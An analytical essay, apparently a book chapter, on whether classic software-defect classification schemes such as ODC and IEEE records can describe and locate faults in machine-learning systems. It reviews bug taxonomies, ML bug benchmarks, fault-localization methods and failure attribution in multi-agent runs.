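Every learned model comes with ordinary code. At the help desk, people wrote the programs that count the words in a message, adjust the weights during training and put each message in a queue. Any of these programs can contain the mistakes that the classic schemes describe. Since 2012 researchers have classified thousands of such mistakes, which they usually call bugs, using either existing schemes or their own. Their results support using the classic schemes for the code around a learned model, but are weak evidence about whether the schemes work for failures of the model itself, mainly because of how the researchers chose their cases.

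### Sorting bugs by type

The earliest trial of an existing scheme was by Thung, Wang and colleagues (2012). *An empirical study of bugs in machine learning systems* examined bugs and fixes from three open-source projects: Mahout, a data mining library; Lucene, a text search library; and OpenNLP, a language processing toolkit. According to Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Thung's team labelled 500 bug reports by hand, using general defect categories that Carolyn Seaman and colleagues had proposed in 2008. The largest group, 22.6 percent, concerned an algorithm or method. Another 15.6 percent were non-functional, and 13 percent concerned assignment or initialisation. Algorithm and assignment are also defect types in the 1992 ODC scheme.

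That is unsurprising, because people wrote these libraries line by line. Lucene mainly looks up words in an index, which requires no trained weights. Bugs are also ordinary in libraries built for neural networks. Zhong (2021) studied bugs in TensorFlow, Google's library for building and training neural networks, and found that their symptoms and causes resembled those of ordinary projects such as Mozilla more than those of Lucene.

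Programs that use such a library are a harder test of classic schemes, because their developers also choose an architecture, an objective and settings. For *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues read 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub code changes concerning five libraries, and found 970 bugs. They started from Beizer's hierarchy and added types as needed. Most of the additions separate mistakes in the model's structure from mistakes elsewhere, so "logic bug", for example, appears under both headings.

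Two of the researchers labelled the posts independently. After the first 5 percent of posts, their agreement was no better than chance (kappa close to 0). They then held a training session to clarify the labels. Kappa was 0.82 at 10 percent of posts and above 0.9 in later checks.

Agreement probably improved less than these figures suggest, because the second measurement included the posts from the first. If the two researchers agreed completely on those by then, an overall kappa of 0.82 implies only about 0.64 on the new posts, assuming the same chance agreement in both halves. They also reconciled their labels after roughly every tenth of the work, so by the later measurements they had been settling the rules together. The first measurement, which showed poor agreement, is the better guide to what a newcomer would achieve with the written definitions.

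Some of the definitions also overlap. The root causes "incorrect model parameter or structure" and "structure inefficiency" both cover a badly built model, but the first makes the program crash and the second makes the model perform poorly. ODC keeps causes and effects in separate attributes so that a team can look for a relation between them, whereas in these two categories the relation holds by definition. Together, the two causes account for more than 43 percent of the bugs.

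The term "bug" had come to include legitimate choices that happened to work badly on a particular problem, as one case of structure inefficiency shows. A programmer's model stayed at 55 percent accuracy through ten passes over the training data. The original program contained no malformed lines, and an expert on Stack Overflow solved the problem by recommending a different optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight.

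Islam and colleagues divided development into seven stages and excluded the first, data collection, as "not related to software development". Their most frequent bug type on Stack Overflow, at 26 percent, was the "data bug", but they define it mainly by the format and structure of the input. In their example, a function that reads image files returns a list containing one number where the program expects the number itself, and adding "[0]" to the line fixes it. A correctly formatted e-mail with the wrong label would be hard to classify under this scheme.

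A scheme in the ODC tradition also needs proportions stable enough to compare, but the share of data bugs varied widely between Stack Overflow and GitHub. Data bugs made up 30 percent of TensorFlow bugs on Stack Overflow and none on GitHub. For Caffe, the figures were 9 and 49 percent. Islam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two sources follow similar patterns, because a test found no significant difference for most bug types. With only five libraries to compare, such a test can easily miss a large difference.

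Humbatova and colleagues studied the same kind of program, but built their own scheme from the cases they studied instead of using a ready-made one. They argue that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is too young a field for anyone to list the classes in advance, and cite Beizer's taxonomy as an example of that approach. Their scheme has 92 types of fault under five headings: the model, the shape and format of inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the library.

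Their decision does not show that the old categories fail, because the researchers had removed the cases that Beizer's or IBM's categories fit best before they began classifying. In an early sample of 100 bug reports and code changes, 97 concerned general programming mistakes or other matters unrelated to the deep learning library. The researchers filtered out such items, then read 1,059 closely and kept 149.

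Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied 226 of the taxonomy's 375 cases. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the posts and code. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once elsewhere. Incorrect use of the library came up ten times in posts and code but never in interviews. Humbatova and colleagues explain that a developer can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question. When they surveyed 21 other developers, 95 percent had encountered problems with training data, and 61 percent of that group called the problems critical. A study that collects its cases only from code and forums will therefore miss some of the most serious problems.

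Two evaluators read each interview transcript and tagged the passages that described a fault. They often disagreed about whether a passage described a fault at all, with only one of them tagging 196 of the 297 passages. When both tagged a passage, they rarely disagreed about the kind of fault, and their tags conflicted only 6 times.

### Sorting bugs by trigger

ODC's other main attribute, the trigger, has also been tested in a simplified form. Some reliability researchers divide bugs into Bohrbugs, which appear every time under a well-defined set of conditions, and Mandelbugs, whose conditions are so complex that the same steps may or may not produce a failure. Du, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, applied this division to 3,555 closed reports from TensorFlow and two similar libraries, MXNet and PaddlePaddle. Fewer than half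 of the reports concerned actual bugs. The rest were mostly feature requests, installation problems, duplicates or reports with too little information.

| Framework | Actual bugs | Bohrbugs | Mandelbugs | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 953 | 78.2% | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| MXNet | 391 | 69.1% | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| PaddlePaddle | 208 | 73.1% | 22.6% | 4.3% |

The scheme worked well for these bugs, leaving only 67 of 1,552 unclassified. A typical Bohrbug made TensorFlow run a calculation on the CPU even though the user had assigned it to the GPU. A typical Mandelbug came from an operation that copied items in an unpredictable order, so the program failed on some runs and succeeded on others.

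Earlier studies had found lower shares of Bohrbugs in ordinary software, with 55.8 percent in the Linux kernel, 56.6 percent in the MySQL database and 65.2 percent in Android. Du and colleagues suggest that deep learning frameworks are harder to test, because developers often don't know what output to expect, and that rapid growth keeps adding simple bugs. However, their figures for the frameworks may be too high, because they generally counted a report as invalid when nobody could reproduce the problem, and Mandelbugs often seem impossible to reproduce. If all 307 invalid TensorFlow reports were Mandelbugs, the share of Bohrbugs would fall to 59 percent, close to the figures for Linux and MySQL.

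Faults in a framework can also change what a model learns. One of the MXNet bugs was an incorrect implementation of weight decay, which keeps weights small, in the AdaGrad training algorithm. Such a fault can affect every model trained with the algorithm, and may show up only as lower accuracy than expected. It is still located in a file, where a programmer can correct it.

### AIODC

The most direct trial of ODC is AIODC, in which Alannsary keeps the original attributes and adds one called "AI", with four possible values. After two hours of training, two annotators applied it to 42 defects from programs that use Keras, a library for building neural networks. A third expert settled their disagreements.

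| Value | Meaning | Defects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Problems with training or test data | 2 | Wrong tensor shape, missing preprocessing step |
| Learning | Faults in the training process | 18 | Unsuitable batch size, wrong loss function |
| Thinking | Faults in inference, logic or decision making | 14 | Missing layer, wrong network architecture |
| Not Related | Defects unrelated to AI behaviour | 8 | Deprecated or missing library calls |

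AIODC also adds a fifth severity level, "Catastrophic", above critical, high, medium and low. It replaces ODC's list of impacts on the customer with quality characteristics for AI systems, such as trustworthiness and explainability.

Alannsary reports a kappa of 0.82. If this refers to the new attribute, the number of agreements behind it is easy to estimate. Two people who assigned the four values at random in the final proportions would agree on a third of the cases:

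(2² + 18² + 14² + 8²) / 42² = 588 / 1,764 = 0.33

A kappa of 0.82 then corresponds to agreement on 88 percent of the defects, or about 37 of the 42. That is good agreement, although with so few defects the true kappa could plausibly lie between about 0.67 and 0.97. The task may also have been easier than it sounds, because the 42 defects have only 17 different descriptions, such as "suboptimal batch size", and all defects with the same description have the same value in the results. If the annotators worked from such descriptions, they mainly had to agree on how to classify 17 phrases.

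Two people can agree on an assignment that makes little sense, so the assignments themselves also need checking. For example, a developer may leave out a layer, which is one stage in a neural network's calculation, from the code that defines the architecture. AIODC classifies this mistake under Thinking, presumably because the layers do the calculating when the finished model answers. But the data pass through the same layers during training, and the repair is to add the layer and train again, so Learning would be just as defensible. ODC classifies a defect by what the correction consisted of, which is easier for the programmer to identify. In this case, the programmer added a missing piece of the algorithm.

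The Data category has a worse problem, because the trial never tested it on a fault in the data themselves. Alannsary's own example of a Data defect is mislabelled training data, but none of the 42 cases is of that kind. One defect under Data is a wrong shape for a tensor, which is an array of numbers. This can happen even when the images and labels are correct, for example if the program supplies a grid of 28 by 28 where the network expects a row of 784. The other defect under Data, a missing preprocessing step, is an omission in the code.

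Alannsary gives an incorrect loss function, or objective, as an example of a catastrophic defect, reasoning that it makes the model diverge permanently. Divergence means that the weights move towards useless values instead of settling. The damage is permanent only for that set of weights, because a developer can replace the loss function, often by editing one line, and train again. Retraining a large model may be very expensive, but that is far less serious than a fatal misdiagnosis, which Alannsary also gives as an example of irreversible harm. The annotators rated nine of the 42 defects catastrophic even though Alannsary classes Keras as only moderately critical. A level for catastrophic harm is reasonable for a system that people rely on, but it should describe what a failure did or could do to those people.

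Alannsary concludes that Learning defects mostly reduce efficiency, while Thinking defects mostly damage trustworthiness and accuracy. The annotators assigned these effects using a rubric that links defect types to quality characteristics, rather than measuring them, so any pattern may come from the rubric. The assignments also don't clearly show this pattern, since accuracy is listed as affected for 10 of the 18 Learning defects, including every one with a wrong loss function.

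### How cases enter a benchmark

The 42 defects came from defect4ML, a benchmark of 100 bugs for testing debugging tools, described in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022). For each bug, Morovati and colleagues required a faulty program to run a tool on, a corrected version to check the result against, and the data and library versions needed to run both. They included only bugs in program code, not those in data or frameworks. They searched GitHub for code changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and in their own search of Stack Overflow they used only posts with an accepted answer. About 5.3 percent of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3.3 percent of those on Stack Overflow were reproducible.

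These rules suit a debugging benchmark, but they make defect4ML unsuitable for testing whether ODC can handle failures of learned models. ODC assumes that a defect has a location and a correction, and defect4ML includes a case only if somebody has supplied both. The help desk's message about smoke in the server room could not be included, because nobody has a corrected program to compare with the faulty one. AIODC found a value for all 42 defects, but the annotators never saw the cases that might have had no fitting value.

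In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) insist on a fix because without one it is "not possible to claim that the reported issue is indeed a fault". This rule is defensible for a benchmark and close to Chillarege's definition of a defect, but it also excludes faults in data. For example, they had to leave out a study of 14 real datasets containing real errors because it did not pair the faulty datasets with corrected ones.

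They then checked whether the faults in five benchmarks were as real as the benchmarks' creators supposed. They judged 305 of the 490 entries suitable for analysis, and required the faulty code, the correction and the training data to match the original report, and the data to be realistic. Only 47 faults, or 15.4 percent, met all of these conditions. In one entry from another benchmark, the original programmer's model predicted how toxic certain chemicals are. The benchmark's creators did not have the training data, so they arranged the list of correct answers printed in the programmer's post into eight columns and used that instead.

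Defect4ML did better than the other four benchmarks, but not well. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 32 of its 100 entries, seven of them because the faulty and corrected versions did not differ meaningfully. Some of AIODC's 42 defects are probably among the 32. Of the remaining 68 entries, 29 met the conditions for realism, and they tried to reproduce those by running the faulty and corrected versions 20 times each. When the reported symptom was poor performance rather than a crash, they required the worst corrected run to be at least as good as the best faulty run, and the improvement to be statistically convincing.

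They succeeded with 12 of the 29. Old library versions or program errors stopped six others. In nine cases the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, and in two the corrected version did worse. The test is strict enough that a small but real improvement might fail it. Even so, for 11 of 29 apparently realistic faults, the recorded fix did not show that the original program was faulty. In these cases, someone had changed a setting, got a better result and reported the problem solved, perhaps after one lucky run.

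The entries in defect4ML also fit poorly with the idea that each failure has one fault. The average fix combined 2.1 separate changes, and one combined 13. ODC could record each change separately, but an engineer filling in an IEEE failure record would have to decide which change mattered.

### Bugs that show only in the score

On average, about two-thirds of the Stack Overflow bugs that Islam and colleagues classified made a program crash, which gives an engineer an error message and often a line number. Other bugs let the program keep running. Suppose the help desk's live program strips accented letters from messages, although the training code kept them. The Polish word for fire, "pożar", reaches the model as "poar", which is not on its list of 5,000 words. The program reports no error, but the model does worse on Polish messages than it should.

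In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created silent bugs like this one to test and train AI systems that repair code. A language model edits a working machine learning project, and an automatic check keeps the result only if the program now crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs (or by at least 10 percent where that variation has not been measured). A second procedure identifies the harmful edits. It undoes edits until the score recovers, then applies each edit alone to the clean project and measures the effect. Edits with no effect on the final score count as decoys.

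This procedure applies Chillarege's definition of a defect experimentally, since the defect is the change that restores the score. Once someone has isolated a silent bug in this way, its file, line and correction are known, and ODC can classify it like any other bug. Isolating it takes more work than confirming the repair of a crash, which a programmer can usually do by running the program once. Each suspect needs a training run, and the programmer must also know the normal variation between runs.

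A recovered score is not enough to close the record. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 22 projects, each with four levels of difficulty, and counted a project as fully repaired only if the score had returned to at least 99 percent of the original and every verified bug had gone. Another language model judged each bug site. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 obtained the following results:

| Bugs per project | Projects fully repaired | Average recovery of the original score |
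|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% | 77.8% |

With ten bugs in each project, Opus 5.5 brought the average score back to 92 percent of the original but fully repaired only 3 of the 22 projects. Wu and colleagues observed that it regained the target score on most tasks but often left individual bugs in place. It could also compensate for a bug by improving something else. After it worked on the projects with a single bug, they ranked higher on average in their source machine learning competitions than the clean originals did. A team that closes its defect records when the score recovers would therefore undercount its defects and get the wrong ODC distribution.

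The check can also miss bugs that harm only a few users. If the accented letters lower the help desk's accuracy on Polish messages by ten percentage points, and one message in ten is Polish, overall accuracy falls by one point. If the standard deviation between runs is half a point, that fall is only two standard deviations, and the bug would be rejected as too weak. Measuring accuracy on Polish messages alone might reveal the bug.

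A domain expert judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real projects. The bugs that a language model rated most realistic were the hardest to repair, and were typically modelling choices that looked reasonable but were poor. Wu and colleagues can call such a choice a defect because they have the clean project and know what changed. The developer of an ordinary project has no clean version for comparison and may never learn that a different setting would have worked better.

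### Code faults behind worse answers

Ordinary software bugs can degrade a large commercial model in ways that look like a fault in its training. In September 2025, after users had complained for weeks that its Claude models were giving worse answers, Anthropic published a postmortem describing three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected under 1 percent of requests to one model at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic. The second was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that prepares the calculation for the chips, and was exposed by a change to the code that selects the next word or word fragment.

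The classic schemes handle all three. The change in traffic is a trigger of the kind ODC groups under workload. The compiler bug matches what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, because it became active only when the surrounding code changed. This bug also shows why a record should list the location of a fault separately from the location of its fix. Anthropic stopped the failures by replacing an approximate method with an exact one in its own selection code. Under ODC, that change would be the defect, while an IEEE record could name the compiler.

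Finding the causes was much harder than classifying them. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not reveal the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Until the engineers had traced the bugs, they could not tell from a complaint about a poor answer whether the cause was a server's configuration or the model's weights. The IEEE standard's separate failure record is useful at this stage because an engineer can describe what happened and leave the cause open.

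## Whether a fault can be located inside a trained model

An engineer could locate each of the three bugs in Anthropic's postmortem, either in a server's settings or in the compiler. The classic schemes call for such a location, since IEEE's defect record and ODC's target both identify a work product. When the code is sound and a model still gives wrong outputs, the obvious remaining candidate inside the program is the weights file. Naming the whole file is about as helpful as naming the whole program, so the question is whether anyone can locate the fault more precisely.

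### A corrupted weight and a trained weight

Suppose the help desk's model stores a weight of 0.5 for the word "invoice" in the usual 32-bit format, and a memory error flips the highest bit of the exponent. The weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and every message that mentions an invoice now goes to the urgent queue. An engineer compares the weights file with a backup, finds the one number that differs and restores it. This fault is as easy to locate as the colour constant in Cdisplay.c. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a natural hardware fault, and the engineer could give the file and the entry in an IEEE record.

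The engineer can locate the flipped bit only because the backup contains the correct number. The number is correct in the sense that training produced it, even if the model's weights aren't good.

For the message about smoke in the server room, suppose the weights of its ten words and the constant b add up to −1.2, so the model gives it a 0.23 probability of being urgent. Here, though, every entry in the file matches the backup. The weight for "smoke" is low because the training code correctly fitted the two old messages about a barbecue.

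To get the probability above 0.5, the engineer must add slightly more than 1.2 to the sum. Adding 1.21 to the weight for "smoke" would work, but so would adding it to "smell", "server" or b. Freie Universität Berlin's definition of a defect requires comparing the file with the most similar correct one, but this doesn't identify a single faulty number. If the most similar file is the one with the fewest changed numbers, eleven files tie. If it is the one at the smallest distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), it has 0.11 added to all eleven numbers, which makes "of" and "the" as faulty as "smoke". An engineer would still pick "smoke" because they know about fires, but nothing in the file identifies it as the fault.

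### Tools that search the training program

Faults are easier to look for in a training program than in a trained model, because somebody chose the program's layers and settings. Several tools search for the bad choice automatically. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these tools on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen programs had artificial faults. The other nine had real faults, and were the only ones out of 58 reported cases that earlier researchers could reliably reproduce.

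Recall is the share of a program's known faults that a tool named, averaged over the programs.

| Tool | How it searches | Recall, one accepted fix | Recall, equivalent fixes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Trains the program 20 times and compares its behaviour with that of deliberately damaged programs | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | Checks the program against 23 rules without training it | 0.22 | 0.39 |
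| UMLAUT | Checks the structure and watches training, using ten rules of thumb | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Watches training for symptoms such as weights that stop changing | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that matched the accepted fix, was at most 0.23. UMLAUT recommended using the softmax function in the last layer for 20 of the 22 programs, although most of them already did. Humbatova and colleagues left such misleading advice out of the scores, so the precision figure is somewhat generous.

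The last column comes from a search for other fixes. Starting from each faulty program, the researchers changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times, and kept those that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one. For the real faults, the alternatives differed from the known fix in about six settings on average. A program that learns badly may therefore have dozens of places where a change would fix it.

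The higher recall figures warrant some caution because the researchers scored each tool against whichever accepted answer matched it best, and a longer list of answers can raise such a score but never lower it. DeepFD also had an advantage on the real faults, which came from the collection its developers had used. It names a kind of setting without saying which layer to change, and without the two cases where this omission matters, its original recall falls from 0.31 to 0.21.

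### Causal tracing

These tools only examine the training program. To look for the source of a behaviour in a language model's weights, researchers have to intervene in the model's calculation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which of these states carry a fact.

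Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and save every internal state. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer overwrite the state with the saved one, then let the remaining layers calculate as usual.
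4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result for a restored state v is a fraction:

recovery = (p(noisy, v restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(normal) − p(noisy))

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.40, the recovery would be (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 43 percent. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the information passes. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the map slightly less precise.

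Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer. On average, edits worked best in the region the researchers had identified by tracing, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked the same claim fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet editing inside that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that traced more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing strength and editing success were hardly related. The choice of layer alone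 explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

That comparison is less striking than it looks, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The high scores are more important because they show that someone can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, just as the engineer at the help desk can move the smoke message by changing any of eleven numbers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. They conclude that tracing shows where information travels, which is a separate question from where to intervene. When they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variation.

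The evidence covers short factual prompts in English and two models that are small and old by current standards, so it doesn't rule out a closer link for other behaviours. But it undermines a common check, in which researchers find a component, edit it, see the behaviour change and conclude that they found the right place. Without trying the same edit elsewhere, they can't know whether the place mattered.

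### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a given fact, so there has been no way to check methods like tracing against a known location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that comparing one localization method with another shows only whether the two agree. To create known locations, they chose in advance which weights could store certain facts. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on text that included phone numbers, e-mail addresses and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

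Boglioni and colleagues then tried methods for unlearning, or removing particular information from a trained model. Existing methods stopped the models from giving out the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attackers could recover the details afterwards. When the researchers supplied the true location of the details, even a simple method erased them so that the attacks could not recover them.

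Location mattered in Boglioni and colleagues' tests but not in Hase and colleagues', probably because the tests measured different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether the model's answers changed, which an edit elsewhere in the model can achieve because one layer can override what another contributes. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the old information was gone, which requires changing the weights that hold it.

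A planted fact resembles the corrupted weight because its location is on record. Current methods still missed it, so their failure to find a location in an ordinary model is poor evidence that none exists. However, the planted fact's location in the larger model was a random scatter of roughly 300 million weights, and ordinary training doesn't confine facts even that much. How far information spreads also varies between models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the same data and unlearning algorithm, models with less entangled internal representations lost less of what they were meant to keep.

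### Features and what they cause

Much recent work looks for units of meaning instead of layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active features, which researchers try to label with descriptions such as "is about fire". An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. If a help desk ran on a large language model, an engineer might hope to find the feature that caused the smoke message to go to the wrong queue.

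Recent tests suggest caution about such a finding, because a feature can match a concept and still do nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy model whose true features were known, and notes that a learned feature can point in exactly the right direction yet never switch on when the concept is present. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the scores researchers use to select features with the effect of nudging those features. For one selection method, the scores were typically more than a hundred times the measured effects.

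Attribution graphs have a related weakness. They estimate the effects of every possible intervention at once by assuming that small changes have proportional effects, whereas rerunning the model measures the effect of one intervention exactly. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a small change can alter which features the autoencoder selects, and the proportional estimate misses this. A graph is therefore useful for finding features that may be at fault, but an engineer should change a feature and rerun the model before entering it in a defect record.

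### Failed runs of agents

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and then chooses the next one. A fault in an agent can also be located at a step in its log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieved a table. The fault can be located at step 16, where another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. At step 19 the system reported five shared films instead of six.

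Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this intuition into a definition. A mistake is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to be correct. Correcting the count at step 19 would also have saved the film run, so they take the earliest decisive mistake by convention. Read literally, the definition always makes the first mistake in a failed run decisive, even if it was harmless, because every step after the correction is also correct.

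Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, and it was right 14.2 percent of the time. Random guessing would average about 21 percent for the agent and 12 percent for the step.

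Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, and DeFA builds a graph of how each mistake spread. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) only prompted newer models. All the results below are for Who&When, where short runs average 9 steps and long runs average 29.

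| Method | Runs | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | Short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Short | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Long | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | Short and long | 72.3% | 52.7% |

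The five commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tried named the right step in 43 to 52 percent of short runs, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the seven small open models given the same kind of prompt. These figures suggest that larger models do better, although Zheng and colleagues see no clear benefit from size.

Scores are far higher when the error was planted. For a newer collection, Who&When Pro, researchers injected one error into each run. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method on word and character patterns in *RecordRoute*, and it found the exact step in 90.9 percent of these runs. When trained and tested on natural failures from another collection, it found the exact step in 27.1 percent of runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the natural runs were about four times as long and there were far fewer of them to learn from.

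Some of the success with injected errors also comes from clues that the injection left behind. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The injection procedure left no written reasoning in the log after the faulty step, so simply picking the last step with reasoning identified the faulty step in 310 runs. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 percent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without that training fell by at most 9.

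Natural failures have no planted fault to check an answer against, and experts disagree about their causes. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one specialist. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper treats such differences as legitimate perspectives. Some probably come from oversights or stricter ideas of what counts as a cause, because the specialists could mark as many steps as they liked. But when specialists disagree about the right way to do the task, marking more carefully won't make them choose the same step.

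Rerunning the agent could settle part of the dispute. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. It proposes restoring the agent to a saved state, changing one thing in its history and letting it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to this when they replayed the Mythos 5 incident from a saved summary.

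Even a correctly identified step, such as step 16, is only a location in the record of one run, and correcting it there does nothing for the next run. The step number shows when the run went wrong, which IEEE would put in the failure record. The agent's name is more useful in a defect record, because an agent has instructions and tools that someone wrote and can change. In the automatically generated systems of Who&When, all the agents used the same language model, so attributing a failure to one of them reveals little about the weights.

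### From a wrong answer to its internal parts

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small models are so bad at naming the faulty step, a rare attempt to trace a failure to particular internal parts. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states, and it usually identified the faulty step more often than the models' own answers did. Part of that advantage may come from the labelled examples used to train the classifier, which could have taught it where mistakes tend to fall.

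Zheng and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Some heads tended to attend to the faulty step, while others contributed most to the step number in the answer. They suspected that the two groups were poorly connected, so they used a vote across the first group to choose a step and pushed the second group towards it. This method named the exact step more often than every prompting method, for all seven models and on both short and long runs. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the rate on short runs rose from 14.3 to 30.2 percent. The test sets were small, apparently 63 short runs and 28 long ones.

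The improvement shows that the models contained usable information that their answers did not reflect. It is weaker evidence that the missing connection was the fault. Pushing the answering heads towards a better guess would improve the answer whatever had gone wrong earlier, just as ROME can override a fact by editing a layer where the fact isn't stored. In IEEE's terms, the mode would be "missing", but the connection was never part of a design document.

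### Missing tools or a missing standard

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, cautions against concluding either that locating a fault is impossible in principle because training spreads a behaviour over many weights, or that researchers merely lack good tools. A failed search may only mean that someone looked at the wrong layer or used the wrong data, and useful features in some models don't imply that every behaviour has a compact circuit.

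The evidence suggests that it is hard to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour because current methods are limited. They miss locations that are known to exist, and scores for identifying the faulty step have more than tripled since 2025. Some behaviours may turn out to involve millions of weights, but identifying those weights would still show which parts produce the behaviour.

Better tools can show what produced a wrong output, but they can't by themselves settle which part of the model is at fault. The help desk's first model has no hidden parts, so anyone can read off what each word contributed to the smoke message, but that doesn't settle which of the eleven numbers is at fault. An engineer with a perfect tool for a large model would be in the same position. Deciding which part should have been different also requires a reference, such as a backup, a record of planted facts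 or an agreed way of doing the task.

Engineers can still use an approximate location. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method. The diagnoses helped even though DeFA names the wrong step in nearly half of natural failures. A defect record can defensibly state the change someone tried, its measured effect and the model version, but not that a particular weight, such as the one for "smoke", is wrong, because no one can check that.

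## Whether the fix identifies the defect

ODC defines a defect as the necessary change and takes its type from the correction, so nobody has to find a faulty weight. Any team that has repaired a model can fill in the record, because it has changed something. But readers learn less about the failure from that record if many other changes would also have worked.

### Seven remedies for one message

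Suppose the help desk has replaced its word-counting program with a large language model. The model receives each message with a prompt, a written instruction to answer "urgent" or "routine". Like the old program, it marks the report of smoke in the server room as routine. The help desk could fix this in at least seven ways, and the last column of the table gives the ODC type that seems to fit each fix best.

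| Remedy | What the team does | ODC type |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Adds 300 labelled reports of smoke, fire and gas and trains the model again | Function, missing |
| Changed objective | Makes a missed urgent message cost ten times as much as a false alarm and trains again | Algorithm, incorrect |
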